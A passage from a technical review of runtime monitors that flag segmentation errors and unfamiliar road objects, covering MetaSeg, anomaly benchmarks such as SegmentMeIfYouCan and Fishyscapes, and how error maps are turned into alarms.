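Rottmann and colleagues tested MetaSeg on the 500 validation images of Cityscapes, using DeepLabV3+ with either a large encoder (Xception65) or a small one for mobile devices (MobilenetV2). They left out regions too thin to have an interior.

| | Xception65 | MobilenetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation quality (mIoU) | 79.72% | 61.85% |
| Predicted regions | 45,194 | 42,261 |
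| False regions | 11,331 | 17,671 |
| AUROC, mean entropy alone | 77.94% | 76.74% |
| AUROC, MetaSeg | 87.71% | 86.77% |
| False regions flagged | 6,851 | 14,976 |
| False regions missed | 4,480 | 2,695 |

The additional measurements raised AUROC by about ten points over mean entropy. They also explained 75% of the variation in adjusted IoU for Xception65, compared with 49% for entropy alone. On brain scans, where entropy already worked well, they raised AUROC by about five points.

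MetaSeg flagged 60% of the false regions from the stronger network and 85% of those from the weaker one. A larger share of the weaker network's regions were false, so more of them crossed the same probability threshold. The AUROC values are almost equal, so the gap doesn't mean that MetaSeg was better at distinguishing false regions from correct ones for the weaker network.

The study does not list false alarms, but its accuracy of 81.9% for Xception65 implies about 3,700. Roughly two in three alarms were therefore correct, a much higher share than the pixel monitors achieved at high recall. However, MetaSeg still raised about 21 alarms per image, too many for a car to brake for each one.

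*Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation* (Rottmann, Maag and colleagues, 2019) reviews the group's work and describes the data as split by region, not by image. Regions from the same street scene could therefore appear in both training and test data, which may have made the test slightly too easy.

The review also covers an extension to video that tracks each region over up to ten earlier frames and gives the monitor the region's past measurements. On KITTI, AUROC rose by 5.04 points over the single-frame linear version, to 88.68%. Part of that gain came from replacing the linear model with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Gradient boosting itself improved little with the longer history.

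Only 142 of the roughly 12,000 KITTI images had human labels, so the team also tried using the stronger network's output as labels. A monitor for the weaker network reached 86.40% when it was trained only on these substitute labels. This approach is useful for a carmaker with many unlabelled recordings, but the monitor cannot learn about mistakes that both networks make.

### The October 2026 re-examination

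In *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked what a system gains by acting on such scores. They used 500 images from Cityscapes and 806 from ACDC, a set of street scenes in fog, rain and snow and at night. Three segmentation networks (SegFormer, DeepLabV3 and OCRNet) labelled every image. The monitors trained on 300 Cityscapes images and then scored the rest.

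The study compared three ways of ranking regions:

- MetaSeg, adapted to the new networks.
- A baseline monitor, also a logistic regression, with 37 inputs describing a region's size, shape, probabilities and predicted class. It outputs a probability p that the region is false.
- The entropy of p, which is highest when p is 0.5.

In each image, the system rejected the riskiest 10% of regions, for a coverage of 90%. Kang and colleagues computed the share of kept regions that were false and averaged it over the images. The table gives the results for DeepLabV3 on the 200 remaining Cityscapes images and on a final set of 400 ACDC images.

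| Ranking | AUROC, Cityscapes | False regions among those kept, Cityscapes | AUROC, ACDC | False regions among those kept, ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaSeg | 0.8420 | 24.709% | 0.7072 | 57.191% |
| Baseline probability p | 0.8375 | 24.464% | 0.7437 | 56.544% |
| Entropy of p | Not reported | 26.364% | Not reported | 58.604% |

On Cityscapes, MetaSeg has the better AUROC but leaves more false regions. A small constructed example shows how this can happen. Two monitors rank the same ten regions, two of which are false, from riskiest to safest.

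| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | Correct | False | False | Correct | Correct | All correct |
| Monitor B | False | Correct | Correct | Correct | False | All correct |

Of the 16 possible pairs of one false and one correct region, Monitor A ranks the false region as riskier in 14 and Monitor B in 13, so their AUROC values are 0.88 and 0.81. At 90% coverage, each monitor rejects only the region it ranks riskiest. Monitor A rejects a correct region and keeps both false ones, so two of its nine remaining regions (22%) are false. Monitor B rejects a false region, so only one of its remaining nine (11%) is false. Monitor A's advantage in AUROC comes mostly from further down the ranking, where it doesn't affect what the system rejects.

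The two measures also combine images differently. Kang and colleagues calculated AUROC over the regions of all images together, so a monitor's AUROC improves if it gives higher scores to every region in a difficult image. Rejection takes place within each image, so raising all of an image's scores equally has no effect. The study does not establish which of these differences caused the DeepLabV3 result.

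The reversal is small. On Cityscapes, where the system kept about 84 of the roughly 93 regions in an image, MetaSeg left about one more false region than the baseline in every five images. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.004 to 0.475 percentage points, barely excludes zero. The results across three networks and four sets of images are stronger evidence. MetaSeg kept more false regions than the baseline in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and the other two were inconclusive.

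The baseline uses much the same information as MetaSeg about entropy, margin, size and border, so this result is not a case against scoring regions. Part of MetaSeg's deficit came from tiny regions without an interior, which were missing from its training data. When Kang and colleagues excluded these regions for every method, MetaSeg was worse than the baseline in five comparisons and indistinguishable from it in seven. They also planned the MetaSeg comparisons after seeing results on the final images.

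MetaSeg beat the entropy ranking in all 12 comparisons, but entropy is a weak baseline for this task. A region with p = 0.95 is almost certainly false, yet its entropy is only 0.20, compared with 0.69 at p = 0.5. A system that ranks by entropy would reject the uncertain region and keep the false one. Entropy makes more sense for finding regions where p reliably predicts the outcome. Kang and colleagues also measured performance on that task, using a loss that is small when p is close to the outcome. When they changed MetaSeg's ranking to reduce this loss for DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes, the loss fell from 0.426 to 0.417, but the share of false regions among those kept rose from 24.7% to 26.5%.

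In bad weather, more than half of the DeepLabV3 regions that the monitors accepted were false. No ranking could have solved this at 90% coverage. If 60 of every 100 regions are false, a perfect monitor that may reject only 10 still accepts 50 false ones among the remaining 90. A system would have to lower the coverage in such conditions. Both monitors also ranked regions less well in bad weather than in clear weather.

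### Errors that a region score cannot flag

MetaSeg's main task and the 2026 study both use a lenient definition of failure, in which a region is false only if it has no overlap at all. A region predicted to be a person therefore counts as correct if it overlaps a real person by a single pixel. Every region also has the same weight, regardless of size. In one scene that Kang and colleagues examined, the ten regions that only the modified ranking kept covered between 1 and 46 pixels each.

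The more serious gap concerns missed objects. If the network labels a child on the road as road, the child becomes part of a large road region, which counts as correct because it overlaps real road. The monitor then has no person region to reject. Estimating the IoU hardly helps, because even if the child covers 2,400 of the road region's 300,000 pixels, the region's IoU is still 0.99.

A monitor that scores the whole image, such as the one Keser and Knoll built for object detectors, does not need a region to score. It can warn of a missed child but cannot show where in the image the child is.

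Pixel uncertainty gives the location of possible errors, but it tends to identify missed objects less well than false ones. *Improving PET/CT-Based Whole-Body Lesion Segmentation Using Prediction Uncertainty-Augmented Models* (2026) reports this for cancer scans, where uncertainty was high throughout both false and missed lesions but identified the false ones significantly better.

### Finding overlooked people

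The Wuppertal group approached missed people by changing how the software turns probabilities into labels. Normally it picks the most probable class. Since people cover few pixels in the training images, a network in doubt tends to favour road or car. Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation*, instead picked the class with the largest value of

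P(c) / f(c)

where P(c) is the network's probability for class c and f(c) is the share of training images that show this class at the same position. Statisticians call this the maximum likelihood rule.

At the position of the pedestrian's leg, 7% of the training images might show a car and 1% a person. The rule then compares 0.67 / 0.07 = 9.6 for car with 0.24 / 0.01 = 24 for person and changes the label to person. On the pedestrian's coat, where the first network of the ensemble gave 0.97 to car and 0.02 to person, the values are 13.9 and 2, so the label remains car.

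Chan and colleagues tested the rule on 200 images from a Volkswagen collection in which drivable surface covers over 100 times as many pixels as people do. With the rule, the network completely overlooked 17% of people, down from 36%. The number of predicted person regions rose from 289 to 857, although the images contained only 368 real ones.

MetaSeg can remove some of these false people. *MetaFusion* (Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, 2019) looks for person regions that appear only under the new rule and do not touch any person region in the normal output. It then uses a version of MetaSeg to predict which of these regions are false, and restores the normal labels there. The table gives the number of person regions, including riders, for DeepLabV3+ with Xception65 on the 500 Cityscapes validation images.

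| Method | Real people missed | False person regions |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable class | 679 | 774 |
| Maximum likelihood rule | 421 | 3,003 |
| Maximum likelihood rule with MetaSeg | 508 | 1,272 |

The rule alone found 258 more people but added 8.6 false regions for each. With MetaSeg, it found only 171 more people but added 2.9 false regions for each. Three quarters of the people originally missed were still missed, about one per image. In tests with the smaller MobileNetV2 encoder, MetaSeg's decisions depended most on whether the region bordered a bicycle, which helps identify a cyclist but is of little use for a pedestrian walking alone.

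An engineer could also assign a penalty to each kind of confusion directly, but would then have to decide how many false detections of people to accept for each real person found. The maximum likelihood rule makes this decision implicitly, by setting penalties in inverse proportion to how common each class is. In Cityscapes, walls, fences and poles are about as rare as people, so Chan and colleagues merged the 19 classes into eight broader categories to keep the rule from favouring a fence over a person.

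The rule can recover a person only where the network gives some probability to one being there. Filtering with MetaSeg improved on the plain rule less for Xception65 than for the weaker MobileNetV2. Chan and colleagues attribute this mainly to Xception65's higher confidence, which left fewer places where the two labelling rules disagreed.

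## Objects the network has never seen: the road-anomaly benchmarks

The maximum likelihood rule can recover an overlooked pedestrian because the network has a class for people. A network trained on Cityscapes has no class for a tiger or a lost crate, but it still gives every pixel one of its 19 labels. In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) gave DeepLabV3+ a street scene containing a tiger, and it labelled the tiger "person" with high confidence. Researchers call the search for pixels that belong to none of the network's classes out-of-distribution segmentation or anomaly segmentation. This task has its own methods and benchmarks, and a good score on those benchmarks does not show that a monitor would catch ordinary mistakes such as the coat labelled "car".

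### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

An input can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the label can be right or wrong in either case.

| | Correct label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A car in daylight, labelled car | A pedestrian's coat, labelled car |
| Unfamiliar input | A road in light fog, labelled road by a network trained only in clear weather | A tiger, labelled person |

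A failure monitor should flag the two cases in the right-hand column, and an unfamiliarity detector should flag the two in the bottom row. A perfect unfamiliarity detector would therefore miss the coat and flag the foggy road. If an unfamiliar object belongs to an unknown class, both should flag it, because none of the 19 labels would be right.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that engineers should judge monitors by the errors they catch, and that unfamiliarity is only a stand-in for error. The team used the known origin of each image to simulate a perfect unfamiliarity detector for classifiers of small photographs and house numbers. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes, the detector typically caught less than 93% of the classifiers' errors. It caught a smaller share when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened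 or pixelated, and it rejected many images that the classifiers labelled correctly.

Even 93% is too high for a car, because the figure depends on the share of unfamiliar images in the test. Suppose a classifier mislabels 6% of familiar images and every image of a new class. In a test with 1,000 images of each kind, a perfect unfamiliarity detector catches 1,000 of 1,060 errors, or 94%. With 1,000 familiar images and only ten unfamiliar ones, it catches ten of 70, or 14%.

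Guérin and colleagues also point out that unfamiliarity has no clear boundary. Brightening a set of photographs reduced one classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%, and nobody can say at what brightness the images became unfamiliar. They also compared six monitors and found that scores for detecting unfamiliar images were a poor predictor of which monitor was best at detecting errors.

### Why unfamiliarity may matter anyway

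A safety case supports its claims only for the operational design domain. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, conclude that a vehicle needs to detect when it has left that domain. Their example is a car developed for Europe that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. The network might label the sign correctly, but the developers would have no evidence that it would do so again. Hodge, Paterson and Habli would therefore consider an alarm justified even if the label were correct, although it would be a false alarm by Guérin's definition.

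*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) is a partial reply to the 2022 paper, with which it shares three authors. It treats the two kinds of monitor as complementary and tests both on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The unfamiliarity monitor measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edge content. The failure monitor checks whether the network's internal values lie within ranges recorded for correct detections. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test images.

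| Monitor | Wrong and rejected, share of all images | Correct and rejected, share of all images | Share of rejected images that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Failure | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| Both | 7.1% | 20.2% | 26% |

The network was wrong on 21% of the images that the unfamiliarity monitor rejected, barely more than the 20% expected from rejecting images at random. Pairing the failure monitor with a random choice of the same number of images would also have caught about 7.1%. The combined gain is close to the sum of the two monitors' separate gains, but this is weak evidence for Dario and colleagues' view that the monitors complement each other.

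The case for the unfamiliarity monitor is stronger for degraded images. Under the heaviest artificial noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images. The unfamiliarity monitor rejected all of them, while the failure monitor caught errors on only 4.7%. In medium fog, however, the network was wrong on only 26.1% of the images, but the unfamiliarity monitor rejected 78.6%. The unfamiliarity monitor is useful for recognising conditions that ruin the network's output, but in milder conditions it also rejects many images that the network gets right.

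### What the benchmarks put on the road

Lost and Found (2016) shows objects on German streets, recorded with the same camera setup as Cityscapes. It also labels children and bicycles as foreign objects, although Cityscapes contains both. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) therefore removed the images with children or bicycles, along with some faulty labels, for their comparisons in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*.

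One part of Fishyscapes has real objects, taken from Lost and Found and labelled more fully. Another part, called Static, has cows, sofas, boats and other things pasted into Cityscapes images. For a third part, Blum and colleagues pasted in new objects from the web every three months, so that developers could not tune their methods to a known set.

SegmentMeIfYouCan has two tracks. RoadAnomaly21 shows animals, unusual vehicles and other unknown objects anywhere in the scene. RoadObstacle21 shows objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on the road, including at night and in snow, and its evaluation covers only the road area.

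| Test set | Images | Unfamiliar objects | Unfamiliar share of scored pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found, filtered | 1,043 | 7 types, real | About 0.8% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 275 | Real | 0.3% |
| Fishyscapes Static | 1,000 | 12 classes, pasted | 2.5% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | 26 types, real | 14% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | 31 types, real | 0.3% |

The main pixel-level measures are AUPR and FPR95, with unfamiliar pixels rather than wrongly predicted ones as the positive class. A random detector's AUPR therefore equals the value in the last column.

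SegmentMeIfYouCan also counts objects, so that a large one does not outweigh several small ones. An object counts as found if its adjusted IoU, the measure MetaSeg uses, exceeds a limit t. A predicted region counts as false if the share of its pixels on a real object is t or less. The counts combine into

F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + missed + false)

and the benchmark averages F1 over values of t from 0.25 to 0.75.

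### Scores from the network's outputs

The simplest methods need no new training. Softmax depends only on the differences between raw class scores, so a pixel with raw scores of 1, 3 and 2 for road, car and person gets the same confidence for car, 0.67, as a pixel with scores of 11, 13 and 12. MaxLogit uses the largest raw score instead, and a low value suggests an unfamiliar object. It would rank the first pixel, with a maximum of 3, as much more suspect than the second, with a maximum of 13.

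In their March 2025 review, *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk compared MaxLogit with softmax entropy on a network built on DINOv2. On Lost and Found, MaxLogit reached an AUPR of 60.2% and softmax entropy reached 36.9%. On RoadObstacle21, both scored 42.7%.

Outlier exposure, which means training with foreign objects, brings a larger gain. Engineers cut objects out of a general photo collection such as COCO, paste them into Cityscapes images and continue training with a loss that rewards high entropy on the pasted pixels. In the review's experiment, this raised the AUPR of softmax entropy to 81.5% on RoadObstacle21 and 85.4% on Lost and Found, but lowered the mIoU on ordinary classes by about two points. Shoeb and colleagues ask whether objects still count as unfamiliar once a network has trained on them. They left Fishyscapes Static out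 of their comparison partly because its pasted objects resemble those used in outlier exposure.

### Pixels that no mask covers

Softmax forces the class probabilities of a pixel to add up to one, even for a tiger. Mask2Former has no such constraint. It typically produces 100 masks, each with a coverage value m between 0 and 1 at every pixel and a probability p(c) for each class. The score of class c at a pixel is

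q_c = p_1(c) × m_1 + p_2(c) × m_2 + … + p_100(c) × m_100

If the object fits no known class, all the scores can be low. A method called RbA, short for "rejected by all", turns them into a risk score:

RbA = −[tanh(q_1) + tanh(q_2) + … + tanh(q_19)]

The tanh function limits the effect of any single large score. Suppose one mask covers a road pixel with a value of 0.98 and gives road a probability of 0.99. The score for road is then 0.97, and RbA is about −0.75. On a crate, the same mask might have a value of only 0.10, and a mask for a car might add 0.03 to the score for car. RbA is then about −0.13, and this higher value marks the crate as more suspect.

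Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, add a check for gaps in the road:

1. Take Mask2Former's road mask and fill in its outline.
2. Treat any hole in the mask as a possible obstacle.
3. Use CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to compare each hole with descriptions of the 19 known classes.
4. If a known class matches with a confidence above 0.8, dismiss the hole. Otherwise, give its pixels a risk score of 0.99.

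This check needs no retraining, but it relies on the network's 20th mask, which is usually the road. After any retraining of Mask2Former, an engineer would have to find the right mask again. An obstacle at the edge of the road might leave a notch in the outline instead of a hole, and the check could miss it.

### Redrawing the scene

SynthCP and related methods test whether the predicted labels could account for the picture:

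1. The segmentation network labels the camera image.
2. A generative network draws a new street scene from those labels alone.
3. A comparison step looks for differences between the drawing and the camera image, and large differences give a high risk score.

The generator draws a person where the tiger was labelled "person", which does not match the stripes in the camera image, and it draws car bodywork where the coat was labelled "car". Redrawing can therefore also reveal wrong labels on familiar objects. SynthCP was the strongest of the older methods that FSNet outperformed at that task on Cityscapes.

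The comparison is difficult because labels leave out most of an object's appearance. The label "car" doesn't record whether the car is red, so the comparison has to ignore the car's colour but still detect the tiger's stripes. Shoeb and colleagues consider the main drawback to be the time needed to segment, redraw and compare every image. Some later methods redraw only the road surface.

### Distances in the features of foundation models

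Foundation models can also be used to describe what familiar images look like. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) ran the Cityscapes training images through such models, which convert each image into a feature vector of several hundred numbers. Their simplest score is the cosine of the angle between a new image's vector and the average vector of the training images. Their most successful score used a normalizing flow, a network that learns how densely the training images fill each part of the feature space. A new image counts as unfamiliar if it falls in a sparse part.

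With the Grounding DINO model, the flow distinguished Lost and Found images from Cityscapes images with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for the best of seven methods based on a segmentation network. At the threshold that accepted 95% of Cityscapes images, the flow also accepted 16% of Lost and Found images.

The score applies to the whole image, so it may not reflect the object at all. Blum and colleagues note that Lost and Found shows housing areas, industrial areas and large car parks, unlike the streets in Cityscapes. A monitor could do well by recognising car parks. Images of the same places without the objects would make the test fairer.

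Keser and colleagues also tested whether unfamiliar images cause more errors. They ran DeepLabV3+, trained on Cityscapes, on street scenes from India. Keeping only the quarter of the images most similar to the training data raised the mIoU from 43.6% to 49.4%. Unfamiliarity was thus related to error, but discarding three quarters of the images improved the mIoU by less than six points.

PixOOD applies a similar idea to small image patches, so it can locate an object. It compares each patch's DINOv2 features with those typical of each known class, and needs no examples of foreign objects in training.

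### The best scores and an empty road

The March 2025 review collected test results for both of its benchmarks. UEM and LR, two methods in the table, compare how well a patch's features fit foreign objects with how well they fit known classes. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Trained with foreign objects | RoadObstacle21: AUPR | FPR95 | F1 | Lost and Found: AUPR | FPR95 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
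| RbA | Yes | 95.1 | 0.08 | 57.4 | 79.3 | 22.57 | 59.3 |
| UEM | Yes | 94.4 | 0.10 | 43.3 | 81.0 | 1.45 | 46.5 |
| LR | Yes | 92.0 | 0.20 | 78.4 | 83.7 | 100.00 | 72.6 |
| PixOOD | No | 88.9 | 0.30 | 50.8 | 85.1 | 4.46 | 44.4 |
| Image re-synthesis | No | 37.7 | 4.70 | 8.4 | 57.1 | 8.82 | 19.2 |
| Softmax confidence | No | 15.7 | 16.60 | 6.3 | 30.1 | 33.20 | 10.3 |
| Deep ensemble | No | 1.1 | 77.20 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 82.03 | 2.7 |

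Progress has been fast since 2021, when the best AUPR on RoadObstacle21 was 85.1%. But RbA, which has the lowest false-positive rate on RoadObstacle21, flags more than a fifth of the familiar road pixels on Lost and Found at the same recall. LR has the best F1 on both sets but must flag the entire road to find 95% of the unfamiliar pixels on Lost and Found. LR relies on the Segment Anything Model, which produces a mask for an object only when given a prompt for it. The deep ensemble comes last on Lost and Found and second to last on RoadObstacle21.

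The 2026 results come from the small public validation sets, so they are not comparable with this table. On the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes, Yan and Elger reached an AUPR of 75.0%, the highest in their comparison, but their FPR95 was 11.2%, compared with 2.5% for a competitor trained with foreign objects. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports an AUPR of 69.5%, up from 46.0% for an earlier method, Mask2Anomaly. Yan and Elger list Mask2Anomaly at 69.4% on the same validation set, which would leave almost no gain.

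On most roads there is no foreign object, so every flagged pixel is a false alarm. A RoadObstacle21 image has about 810,000 pixels of clear road. At RbA's false-positive rate of 0.08%, the monitor would flag an average of about 650 of them per image, and at softmax confidence's rate of 16.6%, about 134,000. An average obstacle in this set covers about 2,000 pixels. FPR95 doesn't show how the false alarms are distributed. The 650 pixels could be scattered specks that software can delete, or a 25-by-25 patch that looks like a small obstacle. The false alarms could also be concentrated in a few images, with none in the rest.

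Counts of regions are more informative. The best method of 2021 found 211 of the 388 obstacles in RoadObstacle21 at t = 0.5 and reported 158 false ones, about one in every two images. At ten images a second, that would be about five false obstacles per second, though many would be repeat detections of the same patch. F1 has since risen from about 50% to 78%. If misses and false regions were equally common, an F1 of 78% would mean about one false region in every four images. These counts do not come from empty roads. Blum and colleagues removed images without objects from their Lost and Found set, and every image in RoadAnomaly21 contains at least one.

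### Problems the field itself describes

Researchers do not agree on what counts as an anomaly. Shoeb and colleagues use "anomaly" for a rare example within a known class, such as an odd type of vehicle, and "out-of-distribution object" for something from a class the network never trained on. Chan and colleagues use "anomaly" for the unknown class and exclude a car in a new colour. They concede that the line between a car, a van and a rickshaw is blurred, which is one reason they added the obstacle track, where the task is only to detect whether something is in the way.

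The review criticises how the benchmarks score methods:

- They give every method the outline of the road. A real vehicle has to find the road itself, and some methods depend on this help.
- RoadObstacle21 ignores predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels. This removes some false alarms from the count, but also correct detections of small debris.
- The default threshold for counting objects is the one that works best on the test labels. An engineer has no such labels for the objects a car will meet, and some methods get much worse when the threshold shifts slightly.

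Shoeb and colleagues consider the existing datasets saturated and want new ones with moving and partly hidden objects, recorded by several kinds of sensor. They also doubt that the largest networks, with about 200 million parameters, can run in real time in a car. Chan and colleagues warn that people may mistake a good benchmark score for a safety guarantee, since a few hundred images cannot represent every object that might lie on a road.

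The review found little research on how a vehicle should use these scores. An animal, which may run in any direction, can receive the same score as lost cargo, which will probably stay where it is.

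## Turning an error map into an alarm or an action

A predicted error map gives a probability for every pixel, but a car has only a few responses, such as braking, slowing down, relying on another sensor or asking a person for help. To turn the map into a response, an engineer has to decide which errors matter, how high the risk must be before the car reacts, and how it reacts. These decisions depend on each other, since an alarm that makes the software re-examine part of an image can be allowed to go off far more often than one that triggers emergency braking.

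### Errors that matter to the planner

Suppose that an object 10 metres tall fills all 1,080 rows of a camera image at a distance of 50 metres. One pixel then covers 0.93 cm at that distance, so a single wrong pixel cannot hide anything that the car needs to avoid. Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021), in *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, used this arithmetic to design a check that classifies a segmented image as safe or unsafe:

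1. Ignore errors outside a critical region. In their test, this region was at the bottom centre of the image and took up 70% of its height and 60% of its width.
2. Ignore a wrong pixel on the border of an object if its label is the class on the other side of the border.
3. Slide a square window over the remaining errors. If the share of wrong pixels in any window reaches a limit, the image is unsafe. They used windows of at least 20 by 20 pixels and a limit of one half.

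If the network labels a thin line of pixels around a pedestrian's coat as road, the image passes. This is reasonable only if the planner keeps a safety margin wider than the line. If the network labels the whole coat as road and the pedestrian is in front of the car, the image fails, because almost every pixel in a window placed on the coat is wrong.

Testing only the smallest window is not enough, because errors can fill a larger share of a bigger window. Wrong pixels at the four corners of a 3-by-3 square fill 44% of it, but only 25% of any 2-by-2 square inside it. To avoid testing every size, the software first rules out windows that are too large for the total number of errors to make them fail. For example, 10,000 wrong pixels cannot fill half of a 142-by-142-pixel window. The software then finds the highest error count in any 141-by-141 window and uses it to rule out more sizes.

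Cheng and colleagues show two Cityscapes images on which the check and plain accuracy disagree. The network labelled 86% of the pixels correctly in the unsafe image and 84% in the safe one. These two images show that accuracy can mislead, but not how often it does. Another weakness is that the fixed critical region leaves out the sides of the image, where a child may be about to run into the road.

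The check requires a true error map, so it works in testing but not on the road. An engineer could apply the same windows to a predicted error map, but would then overlook any dangerous cluster that the monitor had missed.

Newer work on object detectors also considers the direction of an error. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) compares two predicted boxes that have the same overlap with a real truck and the same position error, but one box is more dangerous because it places the truck too far away. *EPSM* (2025) combines object and lane errors in one score and identifies dangerous errors that precision, recall and F1 do not capture.

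Such scores still depend on their designers' choices. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) rates a driving scene from 0 to 1 and associates scores up to 0.2 with a high risk of fatality. The user chooses how to weight the two parts of the score. If the partial scores are 0.5 and 0.1, equal weights give 0.30. Counting the second part four times as much gives 0.18, which puts the scene in the worst category although the perception errors are the same.

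### False alarms over an hour of driving

If a monitor flags 1% of the images in which nothing is wrong, a car that processes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, would get about 360 false flags an hour, or one every ten seconds. An engineer could reduce false alarms by requiring several flagged images in a row before the monitor raises an alarm. If false flags were independent, the chance of three in a row would be one in a million, and the car would have a false alarm about once every 28 hours.

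But false flags are rarely independent. The view changes little in a tenth of a second, so a monitor that flags a shadow or a raindrop on the lens will probably flag it again in the next image. Suppose the monitor still flags 1% of the images, but each false flag has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The flags then come in runs that average ten images.

| Flags required in a row | Minimum added delay | False alarms per hour, independent flags | False alarms per hour, flags in runs |
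|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | About 360 | 36 |
| 2 | 0.1 s | 3.6 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 0.04 | 29 |
| 5 | 0.4 s | 0.000004 | 24 |

When false flags come in runs, requiring three flags before raising an alarm removes only a fifth of the false alarms. An engineer who assumed the flags were independent would underestimate the number of remaining false alarms by a factor of about 800.

The delay can also be much longer than the minimum. If the monitor flags a real error in only half of the images, at random, it takes 14 images on average to get three flags in a row. The alarm then comes 1.3 seconds after the first image, by which time a car at 50 km/h has travelled 18 metres.

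Kuhn smoothed a monitor's output by averaging its last 30 risk scores, which covered three seconds, and predicted a failure when the average passed 0.5. In one test, this raised accuracy from 75.9% to 78.2%. But if the risk jumps from 0 to 1, the average takes 16 images to pass 0.5, so the alarm comes a second and a half late.

### Setting a threshold from held-out failures

An engineer can also decide what share of failures the monitor may miss and derive the threshold from that. Suppose the target is 10% and the engineer has 199 failures that the monitor did not train on. The engineer sets the threshold at the 20th lowest of their risk scores. The 199 scores divide the scale into 200 intervals, and the score of a new failure that arises under the same conditions is equally likely to fall into any of them. Twenty intervals lie below the threshold, so the chance of missing the new failure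 is 10%.

This is a conformal method, like the one Paul and colleagues used for skin images. Stricter targets require more independent failures, and a target of 0.1% requires at least 999. Fifty consecutive images of the same overlooked pedestrian count as little more than one independent failure.

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Pham, Cao and Huynh (2026) tested such thresholds on video from robotic surgery, where a network outlines the instruments. Their monitor uses 22 measurements of the image and the network's output, including confidence, the shape of the outline, its change since the previous frame and the sharpness of the image. They trained and calibrated the monitor on seven video sequences and tested it on three others. To simulate poor conditions, they degraded the test frames with blur, noise and other effects at five levels of severity, which gave 24,750 frames. The target miss rate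 was 10% of the failures.

| Severity | Failures missed, one threshold for all frames | Failures missed, one threshold per severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 50.5% | 9.3% |
| 2 | 22.5% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 6.1% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 9.9% |
| All | 10.0% | 9.9% |

The single threshold met the target on average but missed half the failures in the mildest group. Failures were less common there, so they had little effect on the average. Separate thresholds corrected the imbalance but raised the false-alarm rate on degraded frames from 17.6% to 34.2%. At the mildest severity, the rate rose from 12.8% to 58.7%. At ten images a second, a rate of 34.2% would mean about 12,300 false flags an hour. Pham and colleagues conclude that such alarm rates are too high for direct clinical use.

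The 10% limit applies only while new failures resemble the held-out ones. If fog produces failures with lower risk scores, more of them will fall below the threshold, and the engineer will get no warning from the method. Separate thresholds for each level of fog would help only if the car could measure the fog. In the surgical study, the experimenters knew how severe the degradation was because they had added it themselves. Successive video frames also aren't independent, and the test frames came from only three sequences, so Pham and colleagues describe the limit as empirical rather than certified.

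Replacing the segmentation network can also change which monitor works best. When Pham and colleagues applied their monitor to the output of SAM2, it reached an AUROC of 0.930, while plain entropy reached 0.988. An engineer who updates the network therefore has to recalibrate the threshold and check whether the monitor is still the best choice.

### Re-examining the flagged regions

Some responses do not affect the car's motion at all. In the dissertation, Kuhn used the predicted error maps from the second decoder to select parts of the image for a second look:

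1. Keep only the flagged pixels in areas where human drivers tend to look, as predicted by a model trained on recordings of eye movements.
2. Set the threshold at 0.3 and delete thin lines, which are usually object borders.
3. Group the remaining pixels into up to six clusters, and discard clusters that are very small, very large or nearly uniform.
4. Cut out each cluster's part of the image and give it to a separate classifier, which labels it as one of five kinds of road user or as background.

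Because of the tenfold weighting in the monitor's training, a threshold of 0.3 corresponds to an error rate of only about 4%. This low threshold is acceptable because a false alarm wastes only some computation.

In 4,000 test images, the classifier identified 4,686 flagged regions as road users. Of these, 3,664 contained one, so about one in five identifications was wrong. The table shows how often the classifier named the road user correctly.

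| Road user | Correctly classified | Regions |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 99.1% | 1,255 |
| Pedestrian | 63.4% | 663 |
| Small vehicle | 45.0% | 100 |
| Truck | 41.1% | 903 |
| Bicycle | 34.3% | 743 |
| All | 63.8% | 3,664 |

Without cars, the 63.8% falls to about 45%. The percentages leave out any road user that the classifier labelled as background, so they do not measure how many people it still missed. The same classifier was right on 96.0% of ordinary cut-outs, which suggests that the flagged regions were hard for any network to recognise.

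### Correcting the labels

Kuhn then used the classifier's output to relabel the flagged pixels. Accuracy rose from 67.2% to 67.7% for pedestrians and from 63.7% to 64.2% for bicycles. The average over all classes fell from 78.8% to 78.7%, because the method also relabeled some background pixels that had been correct.

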